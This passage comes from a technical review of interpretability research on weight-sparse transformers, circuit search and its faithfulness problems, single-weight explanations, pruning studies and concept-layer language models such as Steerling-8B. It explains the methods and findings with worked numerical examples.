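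Sparse weights also changed the networks' representations. Each token in a transformer has a list of numbers, or channels, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. As the weights became sparser, activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few channels, even though the limit on activations applied only to what layers read and wrote, not to the stream itself. This would not have happened if sparsity had only made the same computation easier to read.

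### Cutting a model down to one task

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues first divided the network into very small parts. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. The simplest feedforward circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, which makes three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

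They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to continue a loop with `in` if it began with `for`, and with a colon if it began with `while`. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

1. Every node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its value stays fixed at its average over the training data.
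2. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on), where c sets the price of a node. The model's own weights don't change.
3. A final step finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly the target, normally 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. In step 2, gradient descent can't train an on-off switch directly because the switch has no slope to follow. The search therefore keeps the switch but uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute updates. The results depend heavily on the search settings, so the researchers ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

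The same nodes stay on for every prompt in a task and every token in a prompt, so the circuit has to be a general procedure. Fixing the other nodes at their averages also gives more complete circuits than activation patching, a common alternative that swaps values between two paired prompts. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. A node that carries the name has the same value in both prompts, so patching would miss it, but fixing the node at its average erases the name. Gao and colleagues concede that fixing nodes at their averages is still an imperfect test of faithfulness.

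### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues found the 16-fold difference in circuit size by running this search on both the sparse and the dense model. They counted the edges in each circuit and averaged across the tasks. The ratio was similar whether they asked for rough circuits or very accurate ones.

Part of this difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. In a dense model, every weight is nonzero, so ten channels feeding ten neurons have 100 edges between them. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only two of those channels, there are 20. The search minimises the number of nodes rather than edges, so a sparse circuit can have far fewer edges than a dense one with the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace by hand, which was the aim, but a 16-fold reduction in edges doesn't imply that the sparse model's method is 16 times simpler.

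The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When the researchers fixed a circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the network unchanged, performance collapsed.

### How a model closes a string

Gao and colleagues worked out three of the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, because small circuits aren't necessarily understandable. They chose ones that looked simple, so the results show how readable a sparse network can be at its best.

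In the first task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("Circuit sparsity`, for example, it should predict `")`, not `')`. The circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, and a softmax turns the results into shares. The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

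1. The token `("` activates one channel of the residual stream, and `('` activates another.
2. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron reads the double-quote channel and another reads the single-quote channel. This takes two edges.
3. Both neurons write to the same two channels, which takes four edges. The first channel, a quote detector, is positive for either kind of quote. The second, a quote classifier, is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
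4. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote classifier as its value, which takes two edges. Its query is constant, so it always looks for a quote.
5. The head writes the result to one channel at the last token, which takes the ninth edge. A positive result favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

Suppose that in step 4 the query times the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 19 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 19) of the attention, or more than 95%, so the head copies the quote's type almost unchanged.

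The circuit has 12 nodes. Three are the head's query, key and value, and two are the neurons. The other seven are points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, each counted separately.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few edges, someone could have understood the mechanism without starting from a particular task. They also checked the node that writes the answer on ordinary training code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this example for its clarity and say that not all nodes in the circuit are as clear.

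### How a model judges whether a list is nested

In the second task, a different model has to close a flat list with `]` or a nested one with `]]`. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The token `[` activates three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds them up into a single value, which serves as a detector for opening brackets.
2. The head's query is almost zero, so every token gets nearly the same share. The head therefore averages the detector over all the text so far, and writes the average to a channel that the researchers label "nesting depth".
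3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. Its softmax includes an extra fixed score, called an attention sink, that competes with the real tokens. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly the whole share and the head writes almost nothing. If the average is high, the tokens win and the head writes a signal for `]]`.

Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the switch in step 3 happens at 0.15. Ten tokens that include one bracket give an average of 0.1, and the model writes `]`. Ten tokens that include two brackets give 0.2, and it writes `]]`. But the average doesn't depend on where the brackets are. If a comment above a flat list contains a stray bracket, there might be two brackets in 12 tokens. The average is then 0.17, and the model wrongly writes `]]`. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and caused it with such a comment.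 Very long nested lists cause the opposite error, where the model writes `]` instead of `]]`.

The channel labeled "nesting depth" therefore measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, which usually matches the depth in the task's examples but can differ elsewhere. As with the concept bottlenecks, a label that fits the usual cases can be wrong about what the variable contains. Here, though, the researchers could see from the circuit how the value was computed and where it would fail.

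This circuit is harder to isolate than the first. It has six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components that have another 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted components repeat work done elsewhere. For example, layer 3 writes to the "nesting depth" channel in nearly the same pattern as layer 2. Removing layer 3's contribution to that channel raised the model's overall loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the researchers removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. They warn that this kind of simplification can hide superposition if the two components aren't doing the same work.

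### How a model remembers a variable's type

The third circuit is only partly understood. The model sees code that begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. Later, when `current` appears again, it has to predict `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The likely method has two steps:

1. An attention head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`, so that this token now carries both the type and the name.
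2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. It finds the token that carries the same name and copies the type from it.

This is a sensible lookup method, but Gao and colleagues say only that they believe the model uses it, and they found it partly by inspecting the circuit. The variable had the same name in every example of this task, so the analysis doesn't show that the model can keep several variables apart.

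| Circuit | Parts explained | Edges connecting them to the network | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Confident |
| Nested lists | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | Reasonably confident |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | A belief, with details missing |

For the last two, Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. This matters for safety work because a developer may not know which behaviour to look for.

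### What stays hard to read

Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in more complex tasks, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because their networks are too narrow, with thousands of units where sparse autoencoders have millions. Another possibility they raise is that a little superposition across small groups of nodes is useful, in which case wider networks would keep it.

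A node can also have two meanings, depending on its sign. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool for browsing one of the sparse models. One neuron in that model is strongly positive for the keyword `for` and strongly negative for the function `sorted`. The tool therefore labels the two directions separately, as Mack and colleagues did with parity features. Lin and colleagues warn that this work isn't fully validated.

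The size of a value may matter too. The "nesting depth" channel has different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so knowing whether it is active isn't enough to interpret it. Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by allowing each node in a circuit only two values and measuring how much worse the circuit did. Many circuits still worked. But at a fixed total size, the restriction generally reduced performance more in models with fewer nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. Sparser weights therefore improved one measure of readability, circuit size, but apparently worsened another, how little the nodes rely on exact values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for human understanding.

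### Explaining one weight at a time

The circuits explain what some connections do in 20 chosen tasks, but the same connections might do something else in other code. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has one describable role across all the text a model handles. They automated the process, because even a sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights:

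1. Set one nonzero weight in a feedforward layer to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to another language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function tries to specify when the weight matters, for example "the current token is `import` or `from`".
3. Test each function f by restoring the weight only at the tokens it picks out, and then only at all the others.
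4. Keep the best function and test it on new text.

The first part of step 3 gives a score called recovery:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the original model's loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f applies. The same formula gives a second score, the inverse, when the weight is restored only where f doesn't apply. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

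Suppose removing a weight increases the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where f applies reverses 0.0009 of that increase, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where f doesn't apply reverses 0.0001, so the inverse is 0.1, and the final score is 0.9. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5 and fail. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the `import` or `from` description had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

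Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared four models: the sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strict test in the last column uses ten more samples of text and requires a weight's average score to be reliably high.

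| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Among them, sparsity raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Sparse models had higher rates with each of the four language models used to write the functions. Switching between those language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

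Other figures from this study look better for sparse models. Its abstract gives 12–31%. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These conference figures match the table's third column, which relies on a single new sample. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the strict test.

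Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also argue that most parameters in these models can be explained, if one counts the zeros as explained because they do nothing. But about 99% of the Python model's weights are zero by design, so this would be true of that model even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights.

Removing a single weight from the dense models rarely had much effect, probably because many weights contribute to each function, and the method has little to describe when the effect is tiny. The low rates for dense models therefore don't show that what those models do is unexplainable. In the sparse models, more weights had a large effect, and about a quarter of those passed the strict test. Sparse training seems to have made the single weight a more meaningful unit of explanation, while the equivalent unit in a dense network may be a combination of weights.

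Looking at single weights can also correct a whole neuron's label. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest. Some raise its activity for speech verbs, others lower it for verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. Not all of these descriptions passed the test individually, but the neuron seems to combine several functions that its overall activity doesn't separate.

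The functions can only describe patterns in nearby tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role fails even if that role is clear. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. The best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the functions look back eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. A richer language for the functions might therefore raise the pass rates, but a passing function would still specify only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

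## Whether sparse circuits show the network's real computation

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switched off one weight at a time and left the rest of the network running. The search for circuits instead freezes most of the network and leaves only a few nodes running. Those nodes may get the right answers through a computation that the whole network doesn't use.

### How a wrong circuit can pass the tests

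Suppose a model has to finish sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person, here "him". In every sentence the search uses, the two people have opposite genders. Let f be the first person's gender and s the second's, with +1 for female and −1 for male. Three nodes add up to the log-odds of "her", so a positive total means "her" and a negative one means "him":

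A = −3s, B = 3s, C = 2f

A and B always cancel, so the full model's total is 2f, which is correct for any two names. Each node's average is zero, so the search freezes a node by setting it to zero.

1. With only A running, the total is −3s. The genders are opposite, so this equals 3f and is always right. The loss is 0.05, well within the usual target of 0.15.
2. With only C running, the total is 2f and the loss is 0.13. The search therefore picks A, which is just as small and has a lower loss.
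3. With A frozen and the other two running, the total is 3s + 2f. This equals −f and is always wrong, so A seems necessary as well as sufficient.

But A doesn't depend on the first person. If both people are women, A alone gives −3 and predicts "him", while the full model gives 2 and predicts "her".

The search made this mistake because it accepts any small subset of nodes that gives the right answers on its examples. Mean ablation made the mistake possible by freezing the excluded nodes at their averages. With B frozen, nothing cancels A, whereas in the full model B always does.

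Removing parts of a real model can change what the remaining parts do. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed neurons from GPT-2 and examined a circuit of 26 attention heads that other researchers had already mapped. GPT-2 uses this circuit to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing the 30% of feedforward neurons that ranked lowest by weight size left all 26 heads in place but reversed the effect of the heads that copy the answer. The model then preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time. Its perplexity was still better than that of a version that had lost random attention heads (74.6 compared with 140.1), so ranking the models by perplexity wouldn't have revealed the reversal.

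### Drori's replication

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for such errors in models with sparse weights. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on simple stories. The sparse ones had between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero. Drori then used Gao and colleagues' search method on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" for one person, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences like the one above, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

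The original result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. One distinguished "do you" from "you do" by giving more weight to whichever word came first. But four tests suggested that the circuits were not accurate descriptions of the models.

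Drori first invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a man with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real one-person task, but very few for something the model had no reason to learn.

The second test compared attention patterns. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the person's name. The circuit left out that head's queries and keys, so the head gave every word equal attention. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large for names and close to zero for other words. It therefore omitted the step in which the full model finds the name.

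Drori also found that some nodes function differently in the circuit and in the full model. One node in the two-person circuit tracked the first person's gender and suppressed "him" if that person was female. In the full model, its value at the last word didn't depend on the first person. In the punctuation circuit, another node detected questions, but it didn't detect them in the full model.

The last test used two people of the same gender, as in the three-node example. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 for opposite genders and 0.81 for matching ones, so it must have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, using only opposite-gender sentences, and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they had picked the opposite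 of the second person's gender. Other circuits, found with the same search settings, got these sentences right.

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values. Suppose a node contributes 0.5 towards the right answer, in a vector of length 10. If freezing the other nodes shrinks the vector to length 1, normalisation raises that node's share from 5% to 50%. Drori prevented this by keeping the scale from the full model, and the circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The new circuits did better on same-gender sentences for one model but worse for a smaller one.

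These tests don't show that Gao and colleagues' published circuits have the same faults. Drori froze nodes at zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the one-person pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The three-node example shows that freezing nodes at their averages can also give unfaithful circuits, since every average in it is zero, so the two methods are the same there.

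One commenter on the post praised the evidence that nodes change their roles, but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Another described similar failures in related work and proposed a stricter test. A second optimiser would freeze whichever set of nodes outside the circuit raises the loss most, rather than freezing all of them. It would have to choose the same nodes for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break a faithful circuit.

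In the three-node example, this test rejects A because A and B cancel out when only C is frozen. But it accepts A and C together, even though that pair gets same-gender sentences wrong once B is frozen. So even a stricter test needs varied sentences.

The design of the models is somewhat unclear. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, who tested two of them, describe the sparse one as having a sparse core and a dense output head, and report that this design recovers more capability than making the whole model sparse. Drori's post does not mention a dense head and describes the training as almost an exact copy of Gao and colleagues' method.

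### The evidence in favour of the circuits

Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search, not in training with sparse weights. For at least one circuit, the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues have the kind of evidence that Drori's circuits lacked. They correctly predicted the full model's errors from that circuit, and the errors on long lists closely followed the value of the "nesting depth" channel. A circuit like A in the example would have failed such a test.

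They also checked their descriptions of individual nodes by changing those nodes' values by hand. They still think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps internal values between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

Studying single weights gives evidence for sparse training that doesn't rely on the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, which disturbs the network far less than freezing nearly all of it, and still found that more weights could be described in the sparse models, including Drori's. They also tested how much a weight's score depended on the sample of text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers, and its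 nine input weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These results make it more likely that sparse models have readable parts, but they don't show how the parts combine to perform a task.

### Fewer edges without clearer neurons

A circuit can also be faithful but hard to understand. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied DeiT-III B/16, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zhang removed between 10% and 70% of its weights using Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input, then briefly retrained each pruned network. For 100 categories, Zhang searched for circuits much as Gao and colleagues did, freezing unused nodes at their averages.

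| Weights removed | Network's accuracy | Nodes in the average circuit | Edges in the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| 30% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 37.8% | 19.9% |
| 70% | 80.4% | 41.6% | 12.9% |

After pruning removed 70% of the weights, circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than in the dense network. The whole network had 3.3 times fewer, so the circuits shrank less than the network. They also used a larger share of the nodes. Zhang suggests that pruning spreads the computation over more units. But more than half of the increase in node share had already appeared when only 10% of the weights were pruned, so part of it may come from the retraining, which only the pruned networks received.

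Zhang then checked whether the parts had become more meaningful. For every category, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in an early, a middle and a late layer, and measured how well each neuron singled out the category, how many categories it responded to, how consistent its responses were, and how much the answer changed without these neurons. None of the four measures improved consistently as the network became sparser. Features that sparse autoencoders found in the last layer were no better overall, although some became more selective at 10%.

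The maps of which pixels mattered didn't improve consistently either. One test reveals the supposedly important pixels first and measures how quickly the network becomes confident, so a higher score is better. The score peaked at 0.714 with 30% of the weights removed, then fell to 0.663 at 70%. The opposite test deletes those pixels first, so a lower score is better. That score improved from 0.201 with 10% of the weights removed to 0.175 at 70%.

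These results are weak evidence about language models that are sparse from early in training. Zhang's network had learned its features before any weights were removed, and brief retraining may not have been enough to reorganise them. It was also far less sparse. Even at 70% sparsity, a typical neuron still takes input from about 230 of 768 channels, while the neurons in OpenAI's models have a few dozen connections in total. Most importantly, Gao and colleagues widened their networks, which gave features room to separate, while Zhang's network stayed the same width. But the study does show that having fewer edges isn't enough to show that a network has become easier to understand.

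### A language model with known parts

Judging whether an interpretability tool has found a network's real parts is hard when nobody knows what those parts are. To get around this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire for any token, so the layer's output is an exact sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. The model limits activations rather than weights, so it isn't a direct test of Gao and colleagues' results.

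The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, using the same data order and random seed. This let them separate the effect of sparsity from those of width and performance. To measure readability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons in each model and then use only the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate those neurons.

| Model | Correct predictions |
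|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 86.6% |

Neither extra width nor weaker performance explains much of the difference, so this is better evidence than most other designs offer that sparse activation makes neurons easier to label. However, only ten of the 20 new texts for each neuron activated it, and the researchers were more likely to choose texts that activated it strongly, so the test gives less evidence about what weak activations mean.

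The model's circuits were small too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. One of them responded to a character's hunger, and reversing and amplifying that neuron made "eat" much less likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95%, and the median was 12. Korznikov and colleagues froze the other neurons at zero, as Drori did. Zero is less artificial here because almost every neuron is at zero on almost every token, but zeroing all the active neurons outside the circuit at once is still unusual. Freezing the 11 neurons instead left "eat" with about a fifth of its probability, so the model didn't depend entirely on that circuit to predict the word. Each circuit covers a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues required one circuit to work for a whole task.

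Korznikov and colleagues then used the known neurons to test two tools on the middle layer. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output from the output itself, while a transcoder predicts it from the layer's input. Both had the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average cosine similarity between each real neuron and its closest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Yet the autoencoder's reconstruction error was only 3.8% of the output's variation, so it would have seemed successful to anyone who didn't know the real neurons. Like an accurate circuit, an accurate reconstruction can therefore use the wrong parts.

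In another experiment, they trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. It reproduced the outputs fairly well, with an error of 7.8%, but each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. One neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. So two layers can compute nearly the same function even when only one has readable neurons. But the dense layer learned to copy a sparse one, so this doesn't show that an ordinary dense model would learn the same function by itself.

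### Small circuits in ordinary models

An ordinary language model can also have small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They found that about 200 feedforward neurons were enough, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The model has roughly 459,000 feedforward neurons in total.

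Earlier work had compared autoencoder features with the outputs of feedforward layers, which already mix the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect on the answer more accurately. With both changes, circuits made of neurons were as small as those from sparse autoencoders.

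They scored each circuit by how closely it reproduced the model's preference for the right verb:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

m is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's. The subscripts stand for the circuit (C), the full model (M), and the model with every node frozen (∅). A perfect circuit scores 1. With only the circuit frozen, the same formula should give 0, since nothing outside the circuit should affect the answer.

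This is a stricter standard than a low loss. In the three-node example, A alone scores 1.5 and −0.5, while C scores exactly 1 and 0. Arora and colleagues also chose the neurons with the largest estimated effects instead of searching for the best combination, which makes it less likely that a subset scores well by luck. Gao and colleagues found that searching gives much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated effect, so some of that reduction in size may come at the expense of faithfulness. But Arora and colleagues froze unused neurons at their average values, and a commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that their circuits might have the same problem.

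The result means sparse training has to provide more than a small number of neurons. It doesn't contradict the 16-fold difference Gao and colleagues reported, because they counted edges and compared models with the same loss on Python code. Each of the 200 neurons in Llama takes input from all 4,096 channels of the residual stream, so a researcher can see which neurons matter but still can't easily trace how they work together.

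*Sparse Weight Decomposition* tries to reduce the number of edges without retraining the model. In this method, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

A connects the inputs to a set of new units, and B connects those units to the outputs. Suppose ten inputs all feed ten outputs with equal weights, which takes 100 edges. A single new unit can do the same computation by adding up the inputs and passing the total to every output, which leaves only 20 edges to trace.

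On GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, this method gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoders did when both replacements reproduced the original model equally well. It also needed less than 1% as much data. The replacement is only approximate, because real matrices don't factor as neatly as the example, and Yan and colleagues also rely mainly on mean ablation. Their results still show that part of the reduction in edges can come from rewriting a network without changing what it has learned.

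### Where the researchers actually disagree

Some of these results seem to conflict because the papers use "interpretable" to mean different things. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of edges in a circuit. Zhang also found fewer edges, but asked whether neurons had clearer meanings. Both findings can be true of the same network. Arora and colleagues call a circuit sparse when it has few neurons, however many connections those neurons have. Korznikov and colleagues call a neuron interpretable if a short description predicts when it fires, even if no one knows what effect its firing has.

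Drori's objection is different, because only testing can settle whether a circuit predicts how the full model treats two people of the same gender. Researchers could resolve it as Drori proposes, by changing the search to find faithful circuits and then checking whether those circuits are still smaller in sparse models. If they aren't, the 16-fold difference would reflect the search more than the effect of sparse training on a network.

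## Concept layers inside language models

In a sparse network, people still have to work out what each unit or circuit means, and the search for circuits can mislead them. With a concept layer, developers name the concepts first and train the network to match a variable to each one. A bird classifier can work with 112 named attributes, but a language model may have to write about anything. No list of concepts will be complete, so the model also needs a way to represent information the list leaves out.

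### Earlier designs

Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, one for each of its senses. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors vᵢ of the words in the text so far, each multiplied by a weight αᵢ that can't be negative:

output scores = Unembed(Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ)

"Unembed" turns the sum into a score for every possible next word. Since the sense vectors don't change with context, a person can look up which words each one makes more likely, or edit one to change the model's behaviour in a specific way. But the weights depend on the whole text x, and the design doesn't show how the network computes them. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed vectors may be too simple when meanings interact, as they do in "hot dog".

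Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts to language models. To classify texts, they asked ChatGPT to suggest concepts for each category, then used a separate model to score how well each text matched each concept. A model with a concept layer trained on these scores was about one to five percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model on four datasets.

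A correction that sets a concept's score to zero when the text belongs to a different category than the concept closed nearly all of this gap. A negative restaurant review would then score zero for "amazing flavors", a concept for positive reviews, even if it praised the food. This adds information about the correct category to the concept labels, much as giving every bird of a species the same attributes did. The higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts describe the texts better. Human raters did find that the texts that most strongly activated a unit fitted its name, with an average rating of 4.12 out of 5.

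Sun and colleagues added a layer of concept units to Llama 3 8B for text generation, with a layer of unnamed units beside it. The concepts were the categories of each dataset. The output layer reads both layers, so it could get the same information from the unnamed units and ignore the concept units. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make it fail. They tested the model by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, and checking whether the generated text belonged to the chosen category.

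| Dataset | Categories | Concept accuracy, with / without the extra training | Steering success, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% |
| News | 4 | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% |

Without the extra training, the concept units recognised categories just as well but had much less influence on what the model wrote. Sun and colleagues describe the units' influence as close to random. That fits the result on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, but the 21% on DBpedia is about three times the rate for guessing. So the units did affect the text, but readers could not have told from their near-perfect accuracy how weak the effect was.

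### How Steerling-8B gets its labels

Steerling-8B has a similar layer on a much larger scale. Its developer, Guide Labs, trained the model from scratch on about 1.35 trillion tokens, with labels for 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues produced the labels with a system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages, or chunks, and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each. Most chunks were about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. This produced 14 million different tags.
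2. The developers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that weren't coherent. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong in one cluster. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the developers merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the final concepts are topics, but a few cover tone, references to demographic groups, or categories relevant to alignment.
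3. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the chunks and used it to label all 11 billion chunks in the training text.

Another language model rated the labels from 1 to 5 for relevance to their chunks. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the annotator's labels averaged 2.94 on new text. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success because it means the concept is at least minimally present. Steerling therefore learned from many labels that were only loosely relevant.

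Nine people also judged whether the concepts were recognisable, based on lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a particular label. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. In a blind comparison, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. This comparison covered only 34 concepts, and it tested whether a name fits a list of words, which is easier than applying the name to the right passages.

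### Splitting the final hidden state

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. As in other transformers, the last layer produces a vector h for each position, and an output layer turns this vector into a score for every possible token. The concept module sits between the two:

1. The known head gives each named concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and the module adds these up: k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ.
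2. The unknown head does the same for about 101,000 concepts that have no names: û = Σ uⱼUⱼ.
3. The residual is whatever remains: ε = h − k̂ − û.
4. The output layer receives the sum: h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

In the final version, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones count at each position.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y splits into three parts:

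score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the output layer's weights for that token. Suppose h is (3, 1) and W_y is (1, 1), which gives a score of 4. If k̂ is (1, 1), û is (1.5, 0) and ε is (0.5, 0), the known concepts contribute 2.0, the unknown ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5. The 2.0 can be split further among individual concepts in the same way.

The split is always exact because the residual makes up any difference. Replacing every concept vector with a random one would change the residual, but the score would still be 4. Deleting the module after training would leave the model's ordinary predictions unchanged, as with the prototypes in PRISM. The module can affect those predictions only through training, when the developers randomly switch off parts of the residual.

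An earlier version of the design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through the concept vectors, although the unknown concepts could have contributed most of the result. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in Steerling because removing it reduced capability too much.

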